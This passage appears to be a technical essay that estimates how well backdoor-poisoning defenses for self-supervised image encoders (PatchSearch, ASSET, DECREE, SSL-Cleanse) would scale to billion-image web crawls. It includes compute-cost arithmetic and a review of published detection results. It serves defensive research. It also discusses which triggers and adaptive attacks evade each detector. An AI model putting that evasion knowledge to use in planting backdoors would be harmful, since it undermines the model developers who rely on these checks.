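Each round of k-means compares every embedding with every center, and each comparison takes about two operations per dimension. One round then needs

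$$2\times10^{9}\times7.9\times10^{6}\times768\approx1.2\times10^{19}\ \text{operations},$$

or about 22 A100-hours. The 2019 paper *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* reports that k-means converged in ten rounds on its web images. Ten rounds would take about 220 A100-hours, or $440 at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Measurements at this scale roughly support the estimate. In *Flash-KMeans*, Yang, Xi and colleagues (2026) clustered a billion 128-dimensional points into 32,768 clusters, taking 41.4 seconds per round on a single H200, a newer GPU. The reference case has 240 times as many clusters and six times as many dimensions, so the same program should take about 17 hours per round. An H200's peak speed is about three times an A100's, which suggests something like 50 A100-hours per round rather than the estimated 22. Ten rounds would still cost only about $1,000.

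Yang, Xi and their coauthors solved the memory problem. The usual implementation stores a table of all the distances, then picks the smallest in each row. In the reference case, that table would take up about 16 petabytes. Their program works through the centers in blocks and keeps only the nearest one found so far, which gives the same clusters without storing the table.

Clustering in two levels takes much less computation. The 2019 paper first split the images into large groups and then split each group separately. With about 2,800 groups of 2,800 clusters each, a round compares every embedding with 5,600 centers instead of 7.9 million and takes about a minute. However, the first step may split the poisoned images between two large groups, and the second step can't reunite them.

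Developers already cluster images this finely. Vo and colleagues sorted their 743 million images into 10 million clusters of about 70 images each, then grouped the cluster centers into successive levels of 500,000, 50,000 and 10,000 clusters. They describe the first level as computationally heavy and ran the extra refinement steps only on the levels above it. Siméoni and colleagues used the same method for DINOv3, and their 200 million smallest clusters hold about 85 images each.

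A defender can't simply reuse those clusters. Both groups made them with embeddings from an encoder trained earlier on other data, while PatchSearch needs embeddings from a search model. Vo and colleagues also tried an encoder trained on the images they were sorting, but a model trained on the resulting dataset had 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, compared with 66.4% when the encoder was trained on other data. Curating and searching for poisons therefore seem to need different embeddings, so a developer who wants to do both would have to cluster twice.

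Most of the cost comes from the paste test. With 7.9 million clusters, the formula gives

$$\frac{7.9\times10^{6}\times2}{0.25}\approx 6.3\times10^{7}$$

scored images. Each needs 1,000 runs of the encoder, for a total of $6.3\times10^{10}$. That is the same work as embedding the entire collection 63 times, and it takes about 4,100 A100-hours, or $8,200. Grad-CAM adds about three runs' worth of arithmetic per image, which hardly matters. PoisonCAM's masks add 256 and would raise the total to about 5,100 hours.

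The published runtime gives a much higher figure. The test used four GPUs for 1.5 hours, or 6 GPU-hours, and a billion images are about 7,900 times as many as ImageNet-100. Scaling in proportion gives about 48,000 RTX 3090-hours, nearly 12 times the earlier figure. The 8 million encoder runs in the test amount to $2.8\times10^{17}$ operations. Even if the GPUs had spent all 6 GPU-hours on them, each would have sustained only $1.3\times10^{13}$ operations per second, less than a tenth of what the reference case assumes for an A100. The RTX 3090 is a slower chip, which accounts for some of this. The runtime also includes work that wouldn't grow with the dataset, such as training the five classifiers, and nobody had a reason to optimize a program that finished in 1.5 hours. An optimized search would probably take much closer to 4,100 hours than to 48,000, but a defender who ran the published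 code unchanged should expect something near the higher number.

Either way, a large laboratory could pay for the search, but it would add more relative to training than it does on ImageNet-100. There, the search looks like a small extra partly because training goes through the images 200 times. DINOv3's main training run drew about 4 billion images from a collection of 1.7 billion, or fewer than three passes, so a search equivalent to 63 passes would not be a small addition.

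### Cheaper versions of the search

Tejankar and colleagues' tests suggest several ways to reduce PatchSearch's computation, one of which is to paste each patch on fewer test images. With ambulances as the target, 80% of the top 20 patches were poisons whether the method used 1,000 test images or 316. The figure fell to 60% with 100 images and 20% with 32. With Rottweilers, where the backdoor is stronger, all of the top 20 were poisons even with 32 images. Using 316 images cuts the work to about a third without any measured loss in accuracy.

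Using fewer, larger clusters also reduces the amount of scoring. In the table above, 100 clusters with ten images per round did as well as the best runs with 1,000 clusters, while scoring only 3.3% of the dataset. The equivalent for a billion images would be about 790,000 clusters of 1,270 images each. The estimates below combine these changes but exclude the time needed to train the search model, compute the embeddings (65 hours) and cluster the images.

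| Version of the search on a billion images | Images scored | Encoder runs | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, 1,000 clusters | 8,000 | 8 million | 0.5 |
| Clusters of 127 images, 1,000 test images | 63 million | 63 billion | 4,100 |
| Clusters of 127 images, 316 test images | 63 million | 20 billion | 1,300 |
| Clusters of 1,270 images, ten scored per round, 316 test images | 31 million | 10 billion | 650 |

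A defender could also score in two stages, though nobody seems to have tried it. Pasting each of 63 million patches on 32 images would take about 130 hours, and repeating the test with 1,000 images for the most suspicious 1% would take another 40. Of the versions that still cover 63 million images, this would need the least compute, but it would probably miss weak backdoors like the one for ambulances.

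The clusters may add little. The search in the second row scores 6.3% of the collection, and a random sample of that size would include about 63 of the 1,000 poisons. The classifier needs only 20 good patches, and Tejankar and colleagues found that fewer also work. A random 2% of the collection would contain about 20 poisons, and scoring it with 1,000 test images would take 1,300 hours, less than a third of the time the clustered search takes with the same test.

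The clusters still have two uses. Dropping the low-scoring ones lets the search score most of the poisons instead of a few dozen, so it can misjudge some and still work. The paste test also needs clusters because it counts how many images move into one. But a defender doesn't have to start from two images in each of 7.9 million clusters, and the best design for a billion images may be rather different from the original.

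### Whether the poisons would still reach the top 20

All these estimates depend on poisons scoring higher than almost all clean images, which they usually do on ImageNet-100. In the ten tests with ViT-B at a poison rate of 0.5%, the ten highest-scoring patches always came from poisons, but poisons accounted for only 96.5% of the top 20 and 73.5% of the top 100.

Those tests scored about 80,000 images in total, while the search of a billion would score 63 million. Suppose the 1,000 poisoned images fill eight clusters that remain until the end of the search. The search would then run for about 55 rounds and score nearly 900 of the poisoned images. If one clean image in 100,000 contains a patch as powerful as the trigger, about 630 clean images would score as high as the poisoned ones, and the top 20 would be a mixture. If the rate is one in 10,000, there would be about 6,300 such clean images,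 and only two or three of the top 20 would be poisoned. It is hard to distinguish between these rates by testing only 80,000 images.

Web images probably contain more such patches than ImageNet does. A photo agency's watermark, like a trigger, is a rigid pattern that appears on many pictures of similar subjects. An encoder might well learn to group pictures by it. PatchSearch would then rank the watermark at the top because it acts like a trigger, and the classifier would delete the agency's photographs even though they aren't poisoned.

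A person can sort this out fairly quickly, because looking at the top 1,000 patches for five seconds each takes about an hour and a half, and many of them would be copies of the same few patterns. This is a much better use of time than reviewing the millions of images that the classifier flags. Checking the top 1,000 also helps if several attackers have poisoned the same collection. The strongest trigger could fill the top 20, so that the classifier never learns the others, but the weaker ones should still appear further down. Qian and colleagues tested attacks with two and three triggers at once. PoisonCAM's patches covered more of the true triggers than PatchSearch's, but coverage fell for both methods as the list grew from five patches to 500.

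A more basic problem is that the paste test counts an image only if it moves into the cluster the patch came from. In ImageNet-100, the 1,300 Rottweilers fill about ten clusters. If a trigger pulls all 1,000 test images toward the Rottweilers, each of those clusters receives about 100 of them, which is a clearly high score. A billion web images might include 300,000 Rottweilers, spread over some 2,400 clusters of 127 images each. The same 1,000 test images would scatter among those clusters, and a typical cluster would receive none or one, so the score would be close to zero even though the backdoor worked perfectly.

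This happens only if the poisons are grouped with the clean Rottweilers. If the trigger separates them, they fill about eight clusters of their own, and each could receive more than 100 test images. Tejankar and colleagues assume that the trigger causes the grouping, and their method's results on ImageNet-100 are consistent with that. But half of the Rottweilers in their standard tests were poisons, so any cluster of Rottweilers would have been full of poisons even if the trigger had played no part in forming it. The experiments don't show what happens when one Rottweiler in 300 carries the trigger.

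PoisonCAM avoids the scattering problem because it counts every test image that changes cluster, wherever it goes. But with millions of clusters, the centers lie closer together, so pasting almost anything on an image may move it to another cluster, and clean patches would then score high too.

A hierarchy of clusters could solve this problem. The search could draw its images from the small clusters but count moves between large ones, such as the 25,000 at the top of DINOv3's hierarchy. All the Rottweilers might then count as one destination or a handful. This should restore the score with almost no extra computation, since the higher levels need little. The idea is untested, though, and Grad-CAM would still need a cluster center close enough to the poisoned images to highlight the trigger and not the dog.

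PatchSearch also ranks patches poorly when the search model's backdoor is weak. It failed with a small MoCo v2 encoder, where only about half of the top 20 patches contained the trigger. If 1,000 poisons in a billion images produce a backdoor as weak as that encoder's, finer clusters won't help much.

### Triggers of unknown size or shape

The 60×60-pixel window suits a 50×50 trigger, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger's size. A window that is much too small captures only a fragment of the trigger, which may have no effect, while one that is much too large also includes part of the dog.

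Tejankar and colleagues propose trying several window sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average. A good window size gives the poisons very high scores and the other images low ones, while a bad one gives nearly all images similar scores. In their tests, this rule always picked the size that found the most poisons. Using it, PatchSearch handled triggers of 75×75 and 100×100 pixels, as well as an attack that pasted the trigger five times on each poison, covering about a quarter of the image.

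The rule works because poisons make up a noticeable part of the scored images, up to 8% on ImageNet-100. Suppose that a poison moves 500 test images and that a clean image moves 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Without poisons, the ratio of the scores' standard deviation to their average is 1. With 8% poisons, the ratio rises to about 2.7, which is easy to notice. With 1,000 poisons among 63 million scored images, it would be about 1.02, and the ordinary differences between window sizes would hide such a small increase.

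A defender could compare the highest scores for each window size instead of the overall spread. But this requires scoring enough images at every size to include some poisons, so the defender can't choose the size from a small sample first. Scoring at five sizes would take five times the compute, or about 20,000 A100-hours with the original test and 3,200 with the clustered version in the table that uses the least compute.

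No window size helps if the trigger isn't a patch. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes an attack that changes the strength of certain fine or coarse patterns across the whole image, and it also works on self-supervised encoders. A 60×60 window covers about 7% of a 224×224 image, so PatchSearch would paste only a small piece of a faint pattern and most likely measure no effect. PoisonCAM's masks would hide a similarly small part of the pattern.

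Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. An attacker who has read the paper can choose another kind of trigger, and the success of BLTO's invisible trigger on ImageNet-100 suggests that the attacker would give up little by doing so. A defender who runs PatchSearch for 4,100 GPU-hours could find a colored square in 1,000 dog photos and still know very little about attacks that use other kinds of trigger.

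## Would ASSET's trained detector work on a billion images?

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate network, the detector, to respond differently to poisoned and clean images. Unlike PatchSearch, it makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. Training the detector requires the suspect images, a search model trained on them, and a "base set" of about 1,000 images known to be clean. None of these images need labels.

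In the ASSET paper's self-supervised tests, the detector found at least 88% of the poisoned images, including ones with an invisible trigger. A large laboratory could probably afford to run it on a billion images. It is much less clear whether the training would still separate poisoned images from clean ones if only one image in a million were poisoned.

### Lowering a loss and raising it again

The detector turns an image $x$ into $k$ numbers, $f_1(x)$ to $f_k(x)$. Its loss is the variance of these numbers around their average $\bar f(x)$:

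$$L(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when all the outputs are equal and grows as they spread apart.

Training alternates between lowering the loss on a batch of base-set images and raising it on a batch of suspect images. Most of the suspect images are clean and resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing lowers the loss on the poisons, because no image in the base set contains the trigger. After enough rounds, an image with a high loss is probably a poison.

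The trouble starts when poisons are rare. Let $\pi$ be their share of the suspect images, and let $g_b$, $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the average gradients of the loss for base images, clean suspect images and poisons. A gradient is the direction in which the detector's weights must move to raise the loss. One round of both steps moves the weights in proportion to

$$(1-\pi)\,g_c+\pi\,g_p-g_b,$$

which equals $\pi(g_p-g_c)$ if the base set is perfectly representative, so that $g_b=g_c$. The useful part of the movement therefore shrinks in proportion to $\pi$.

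A real base set is never perfectly representative. The average over 1,000 random images typically differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3%, of the spread between images. If poisons differ from clean images about as much as clean images differ from each other, the useful part is well above this error at a poison rate of 20%, but about 30,000 times smaller than the error at a rate of one in a million.

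Pan and colleagues saw the problem long before that point. On labeled CIFAR-10 images with a patch trigger, the simple loop found 96.6% of the poisons at a poison rate of 20%. At 5%, it found 39.0% and flagged 37.3% of the clean images, so it was hardly better than guessing. It also fails when a backdoor takes many rounds of training to form, because the detector memorizes which images came from the base set and gives all the others a high loss.

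### Picking suspicious images in each batch

ASSET deals with both problems by adding an inner loop. Before each raising step, the loop picks the images in the batch most likely to be poisons, and the detector raises the loss only on those.

To pick them, a small network with 128 hidden units takes the search model's output for each image and is trained to output 0 for images from the base set and 1 for images from the suspect batch. Clean images appear in both, so the network can't classify them confidently. Poisoned images appear only in the suspect batch, so they should score close to 1. A statistical rule called adjusted outlyingness then selects the images with extreme scores, so the number selected can vary by batch. Adding the inner loop raised detection at the 5% rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

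After training, ASSET needs a loss threshold for flagging images. Pan and colleagues set aside the half of the images with the highest losses, which removes every poison if poisons make up less than half of the data and have the highest losses. They then fit a normal curve to the remaining losses and flag every image whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below $10^{-6}$. Splitting the losses into two groups doesn't work, because poisons are so rare that the split tends to divide the clean images instead.

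This cutoff is less strict than it looks because the curve is fitted to the lower half of the losses, which has a smaller spread and a lower average than the whole set, so the curve is too narrow. If the losses of clean images followed a normal curve with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 1, the cutoff would lie 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations above their average, and roughly 0.2% to 1% of clean images would exceed it. Real losses may not follow a normal curve, but the false positive rates measured on unlabeled images are about this size. On a billion images, the rule would probably flag millions of clean ones whether or not there was an attack. A defender could instead rank the images by loss and inspect those with the highest losses.

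### Results on unlabeled images

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on ImageNet-100 with combinations of four encoder training methods and three triggers: a checkerboard, the colored square from Saha and colleagues, and CTRL's invisible pattern. ASSET found 88.6% to 98.8% of the poisoned images. Its false positive rates were 0.10% to 0.34%, slightly better than PatchSearch's 0.36% with BYOL.

The detection rate was lowest, at 88.6%, for the colored square with BYOL. Removing the flagged images in that case still cut the number of misassigned test images from 263 to 19, compared with 7 without an attack. CTRL succeeded on 24% to 41% of triggered images before filtering and on about 2% or fewer afterwards. Chen and colleagues later found that CTRL almost failed on ImageNet-100, so the attack seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

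The comparison with older detectors used CIFAR-10 and an encoder trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images flagged.

| Detector | Checkerboard | Colored square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% / 7.9% | 0.4% / 7.9% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 5.8% / 7.6% | 6.2% / 7.6% | 20.2% / 1.3% |
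| Activation clustering | 6.7% / 28.6% | 9.9% / 28.4% | 36.8% / 21.3% |
| Beatrix | 0.9% / 7.9% | 2.8% / 7.8% | 73.4% / 2.8% |
| ASSET | 91.5% / 0.7% | 96.0% / 0.3% | 97.4% / 0.7% |

Spectral signatures flags embeddings that lie far out along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Activation clustering groups the network's internal responses and discards a suspicious group, and Beatrix checks for unusual correlations between features. Anti-backdoor learning flags images with an unusually low loss early in training. All four methods were designed for labeled data. Without labels, Pan and colleagues had to run Beatrix and activation clustering on all the images together instead of on one category at a time. Beatrix had the best average among the older detectors, 25.7%.

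On the two visible triggers, every older detector flagged a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean images, so deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more poisons. Pan and colleagues think the visible triggers produced backdoors too weak to make the encoder respond differently to poisons. The missing labels probably matter too, because a trigger may be the most striking difference among pictures of one category, but in a mixed collection the differences between frogs and trucks are much larger. A web collection has far more subjects than CIFAR-10, so these detectors are unlikely to do better there.

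Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), was the best of the older detectors on labeled data. Like ASSET, it needs a clean set, but it also needs labels.

Pan and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 poison rate for the two visible triggers as 0.5% in some tables and 5% in others. The true rate was evidently 5%, because the older detectors' results are all multiples of 0.04%, or one in 2,500, and 2,500 images is half of one CIFAR-10 category, or 5% of the training set. The lowest rate they tried on unlabeled images was therefore 0.5%, on ImageNet-100, which is 5,000 times higher than one in a million.

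The defender also has to choose $k$, the number of outputs. Pan and colleagues normally set it to the number of categories, which nobody knows for a web collection. When they varied it from 5 to 1,000, ASSET always found more than 92% of the CTRL poisons, but the false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 2.81%. On a billion images, false alarms would rise from 200,000 to 28 million, so a small $k$ seems safer.

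### Tests by other groups

Researchers who compared ASSET with their own detectors got worse results from it. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, ran it on encoders with several kinds of backdoor. It found 89.6% of the CTRL poisons but also flagged 30.2% of the clean images. Against DRUPE, an attack designed to make poisoned embeddings blend in, it found 94.8% of the poisons and flagged 27.6% of the clean images when 1% of the images were poisons. They also found its nested-loop training unstable and reported results from the best round for each attack. A real defender couldn't choose that round without knowing which images are poisons.

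These conditions differ from the original ones. Half of the images in the CTRL test were poisoned, and a DRUPE attacker manipulates the encoder's training directly instead of only planting images. False positive rates of 0.7% and 30% for the same trigger still suggest that ASSET needs careful tuning. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports a detection rate of 7%, but this is weaker evidence because every training image was poisoned and ASSET assumes that at most half are.

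A result on labeled data may matter more for web images, where some subjects are far more common than others. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ASSET on versions of CIFAR-10 with categories of unequal size. With equal categories, ASSET found 89.9% of the poisons that used a patch trigger. It found 60.0% when one category was ten times as large as the others, and none when it was a hundred times as large. They attribute the failure to batches that contain few poisons or none. But shrinking nine of the ten categories to a hundredth of their size also cuts the dataset from 50,000 images to about 5,450, so the number of poisons probably fell too. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer poisons from the effect of unequal categories.

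### What the training would cost

Pan and colleagues published timings only for labeled CIFAR-10 on an Nvidia 2080 Ti. Training the poisoned model took 1,800 seconds, and ASSET took another 1,800. Most of the older detectors that reuse the poisoned model added between 63 and 782 seconds.

A billion images are 20,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000, so scaling that hour proportionally gives 20,000 GPU-hours. CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels, and 224×224 images have 49 times as many pixels, which would bring the total to nearly a million hours on the same GPU. This estimate is very rough because a defender would use a newer GPU and a different network. With unlabeled data, the defender also has to raise the variance loss, and Pan and colleagues found that training reaches good detection faster with a loss that uses labels.

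Counting passes over the data gives a better estimate. In ASSET's main tests on labeled data, the poisoned model trained for 200 passes. If the timed run did the same, ASSET took as long as 200 training passes. In the reference case, a training pass takes 195 A100-hours, about three times as long as an embedding pass, so 200 passes take 39,000 A100-hours and cost $78,000.

The detector may need far less training than that. Two hundred passes over CIFAR-10 amount to 10 million images, which is 1% of the reference collection. The number of times a poisoned image appears during training probably matters more. In the test with the fewest poisoned images, 25, they would have appeared about 5,000 times in total. With 1,000 poisoned images in a billion, five passes would reach the same number.

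| Amount of training | Encounters with a poison | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million images, as on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 130 |
| 5 passes over a billion images | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| 200 passes over a billion images | 200,000 | 39,000 |

Each estimate includes 130 hours for computing the search model's embeddings and the final losses. None of them includes training the search model.

The middle version costs about $2,200 at the assumed price, less than PatchSearch's original paste test. Computing cost is therefore unlikely to prevent ASSET from being used on a billion images.

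### When almost no batch contains a poison

Pan and colleagues cite a classic statistical result that guarantees a perfect detector exists if poisons never occur naturally among clean images, but not that training will find it when there are 1,000 poisons in a billion images.

The lowest poison rate tested was 0.05%, or 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and these tests used labels. ASSET caught all 25 poisons with a patch trigger and missed four of those with a faint picture blended over the image. At that rate, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images would contain a poison, so ASSET can apparently work even when most batches have none. This is probably because the wrongly selected images differ from batch to batch and pull the detector in different directions, while the poisons all pull it the same way.

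If one image in a million is poisoned and each batch holds 1,000 images, one batch in a thousand contains a poison. If the inner loop selects ten images from each batch, one pass over a billion images would select 10 million, of which at most 1,000, or one in 10,000, would be poisons. At a poison rate of 0.05%, as many as one in 20 of the selected images could be poisons.

The remaining images would mostly be clean ones that look unlike the base set, such as sheet music or microscope slides. They would pull the detector in consistent directions, because sheet music, for example, appears in many batches and looks much the same each time. With 100,000 pages of it in the collection and none in the base set, the detector would probably learn to recognize sheet music long before it learned the trigger.

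All this depends on how many poisons an attack needs. If it needs 0.5% of a billion images, a batch of 1,000 contains five poisons on average, as in the ImageNet-100 tests. ASSET might then work about as well as it did there, provided the base set covers the more varied clean images.

### Finding clean images that represent the web

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET with poisons in the base set, again on labeled CIFAR-10 with 5% poisons. ASSET found 99.5% of the poisons in the training set when none of the 1,000 base images were poisoned, 85.4% when one was, 78.7% when five were, and 0.16% when ten were.

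They also tried base sets from other datasets. With images from CIFAR-100, ASSET found 98.6% of the poisons, almost as many as with CIFAR-10's own images. With STL-10 it found 87.3%, and with a dataset of traffic signs it found none and flagged every clean image. CIFAR-100 has different categories from CIFAR-10 but comes from the same source, while STL-10 shares most of CIFAR-10's categories but comes from a different source. Where the images come from and how they were processed may therefore matter at least as much as what they show. That is a reason not to use a carefully made collection like ImageNet as the base set for raw web images.

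The obvious alternative is a random sample of the suspect collection. If one image in a million is poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a poisoned image, so the defender could use it without inspecting it. If the rate is 0.5%, the sample contains five poisoned images on average. A defender who doesn't know the rate has to inspect the sample, which takes about 80 minutes at five seconds per image and doesn't help if the trigger is invisible.

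An automatic method might be able to find the clean images. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes Meta-Sift, which selects 1,000 clean images from a poisoned dataset. Two other defenses worked slightly better with these images than with randomly chosen clean ones. That test used the labeled traffic-sign dataset, and it's unclear whether the method would work on unlabeled web images.

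A thousand images may also be too few. On CIFAR-10, ASSET still found 98.2% of the poisons with a base set of only ten images, but those included one from each category. For the same coverage of a web collection divided into 25,000 coarse clusters, as for DINOv3, the defender would need one image per cluster, which would take about 35 hours to inspect. For a 95% chance of including a rarer subject, with 10,000 pictures among a billion, the defender would need 300,000 random images, which would take more than 400 hours to inspect.

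An uninspected sample of 300,000 images has about a 26% chance of containing at least one of the 1,000 poisons. One poison among 300,000 images probably does less harm than one among 1,000, because it would rarely come up in training. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Larger batches, longer lists and a first filter

The small network in the inner loop uses only stored embeddings, so it could handle much larger batches. The embeddings of a million images take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. A batch that size would contain one poison on average. But it would also contain a thousand times as many unusual clean images as the original batch, so selecting the same share of each batch wouldn't raise the proportion of poisons among the selected images.

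Selecting far fewer images would help. The defender could score all the embeddings and keep only the 10,000 images with the highest scores. If the poisons scored above 99.999% of the clean images, they would make up about 10% of this list, a larger share than in the case where ASSET worked with 25 poisons. The arithmetic would take an A100 only a few seconds per pass, although reading the embeddings would take longer. The main difficulty is training the small network. Poisons contribute about a millionth of its loss on the suspect images, so it would be unlikely to rank them that high unless the encoder already placed them far from everything else.

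Filtering the dataset first with a detector that needs less compute looks more promising. If that detector flagged 95% of the poisons and 0.1% of the clean images, as in the earlier example, ASSET would have to check about a million images, 950 of them poisons. That poison rate is nearly twice the lowest one in the tests. Even 200 training passes over those images would take only 39 A100-hours.

The base set would have to change too, because the filter selects unusual images and a random sample of the original collection would no longer represent them. The defender would draw the base set from the million flagged images and inspect it. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one poison on average. A sample of 100 would usually contain none, and on CIFAR-10 a base set of 100 worked almost as well as one of 1,000. The plan needs a filter that rarely misses a poison, and nobody seems to have tried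 ASSET on filtered images.

### Attackers who know the method

Pan and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt their poisons to ASSET, using labeled CIFAR-10. Their strongest attacker has the defender's data, base set and network designs, trains the same detector, and adds noise to each poison to lower that poison's loss. For a patch trigger, the noise reduced the share of poisons found from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the attack still succeeded on 58.3% of triggered images after filtering. For most other triggers, the noise also weakened the backdoor, so the attacker gained less.

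When the attacker didn't know which network design the defender used, ASSET found at least 83.4% of the poisons. After filtering, no attack succeeded on more than 9% of triggered images. For one trigger, though, ASSET also flagged 47.1% of the clean images.

Someone who plants images on the web normally can't see the base set or the rest of the crawl, so the weaker attacker is more realistic. A public collection like LAION-5B gives the attacker more information. But at this scale, the attacker may not need to adapt each poison to the detector if the attack can succeed with so few poisons that the inner loop almost never processes one.

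## Can a scan of the finished encoder replace a search of the images?

PatchSearch and ASSET both work poorly when poisons are rare, because each has to come across some of them among the images. A scan of the finished encoder avoids this problem because it needs only the encoder's weights and about 1,000 ordinary images. It uses trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from a trained model by optimization. The scan works equally well on two encoders with equally strong backdoors, even if one learned its backdoor from 0.5% of its training images and the other from one in a million.

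Researchers first developed trigger inversion for classifiers. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. An encoder has no classes, and training a classifier on top helps only if the target is one of that classifier's classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored an encoder so that it treated images with the trigger like a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a digit classifier built on it, but not in classifiers for traffic signs or everyday objects.

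### A patch that makes all images look alike

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, works on the encoder directly. It relies on the fact that a backdoor can make an encoder produce nearly the same embedding for very different images. In one backdoored encoder, the embeddings of 1,024 clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding the trigger to the images raised the similarity to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

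DECREE looks for any small patch that has this effect. It optimizes a pattern $t$ and a mask $a$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. A stamped image is then

$$x'=(1-a)\,x+a\,t.$$

With $E$ for the encoder and $B$ for the number of images in a batch, DECREE solves

$$\min_{a,t}\ \|a\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{p=1}^{B}\sum_{q=1}^{B}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99,$$

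where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. A large enough mask always works, because pasting the same pattern over the whole picture makes all pictures identical. The size of the smallest mask is therefore what matters. DECREE divides it by the largest possible size and calls the encoder backdoored if the result is below 10%.

The mask DECREE finds can be much smaller than the real trigger. When the trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image, the mask covered 3.7%, and when the square covered 19.1%, the mask covered 4.9%. Feng and colleagues think the encoder had learned only part of the square.

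DECREE was tested on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The backdoored ones formed three equal groups, based on the dataset the target came from, and each group was compared with the same clean encoders. DECREE classified 99.1% of the encoders correctly in two of these comparisons and 97.7% in the third. Overall, it missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones.

DECREE scanned an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 in 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier first. DECREE also worked with as few as 50 images, and with images from outside the training dataset.

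### The cost of a scan

The computation depends on the number of optimization steps, the number of images per step and the size of the encoder. Feng and colleagues used batches of 128 images but don't give the number of steps. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, reran DECREE with 400 steps. Each step runs the encoder and then works backward through it to find out how to change the mask and pattern, which takes about three times the arithmetic of computing embeddings. For a ViT-B in the reference case, a scan would take

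$$\frac{400\times128\times3\times3.5\times10^{10}}{1.5\times10^{14}}\approx36\ \text{seconds}$$

on an A100, or about two cents at the assumed price. The number of training images doesn't appear in this formula. One pass over a billion images takes about 6,500 times as long.

The number of steps is uncertain because a ViT-B might need more than the encoders in these tests. *InverTune* (2025) gives the estimate some support, reporting that its trigger reconstruction for CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, typically converges within a few hundred steps.

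Real programs may also run much more slowly than the formula suggests. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scanned CLIP models with a ViT-B image encoder for 50 candidate targets in less than an hour on one A100. That is up to 72 seconds per target, although by the same formula the image encoder's work should take less than a second. Some of the difference arises because these models also process text for every image and every class. Even if DECREE took 100 times as long as estimated, a scan would take only an hour.

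### Which backdoors DECREE was tested on

Most of the 333 backdoored encoders don't represent the threat from poisoned web images. Feng and colleagues made 297 of them with BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker takes a clean encoder and trains it further until every image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as one chosen picture. This produces exactly the effect DECREE tests for. They made the other 36 by poisoning captioned images, as Carlini and Terzis had done. They also kept only strong backdoors, which for BadEncoder meant a success rate of at least 99%.

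The appendix adds three attacks in which the attacker only plants images, without captions or control over training. Feng and colleagues report mask sizes for these attacks but no detection rates.

| Attack | How the backdoor gets into the encoder | DECREE's result |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | the attacker trains the encoder | 297 of 297 flagged |
| Carlini and Terzis | poisoned images with captions | 33 of 36 flagged |
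| Zhang and colleagues | poisoned images | mask of about 8%, flagged |
| Saha and colleagues | poisoned images | mask of about 23%, missed |
| CTRL | poisoned images with an invisible trigger | mask of about 23%, missed |

DECREE can therefore detect some backdoors planted by data poisoning, but it missed the colored-square attack that PatchSearch was designed to stop. A defender who ran PatchSearch only after DECREE flagged an encoder would probably never run it against that attack.

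Feng and colleagues attribute the miss to the weakness of the backdoor, which succeeded on fewer than 10% of triggered images in their test. That explanation is probably incomplete. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on which the colored-square attack succeeded 32% to 48% of the time, and they report that DECREE's accuracy was still about 50%, no better than guessing. They report about the same accuracy on CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image, while DECREE was designed for patches.

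They also point out that triggers from such attacks don't consistently give different images similar embeddings. This makes sense if the encoder learned the trigger from hundreds of different Rottweiler pictures. Adding the trigger to a picture of a truck may move the picture's embedding close enough to the Rottweilers to fool a classifier, without making it nearly identical to the embedding of a teapot with the same trigger. Even the real trigger would then fail DECREE's 0.99 condition.

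### Testing one candidate target at a time

SSL-Cleanse is designed to detect the two attacks that DECREE missed. Like Neural Cleanse, it looks for a separate trigger for each of many candidate targets, but its targets are clusters of embeddings instead of classes.

The method first has to choose the number of clusters, $K$. It runs k-means with several values of $K$ and computes a silhouette score for each. For a single image, the score is

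$$\frac{d_{\text{out}}-d_{\text{in}}}{\max(d_{\text{in}},d_{\text{out}})},$$

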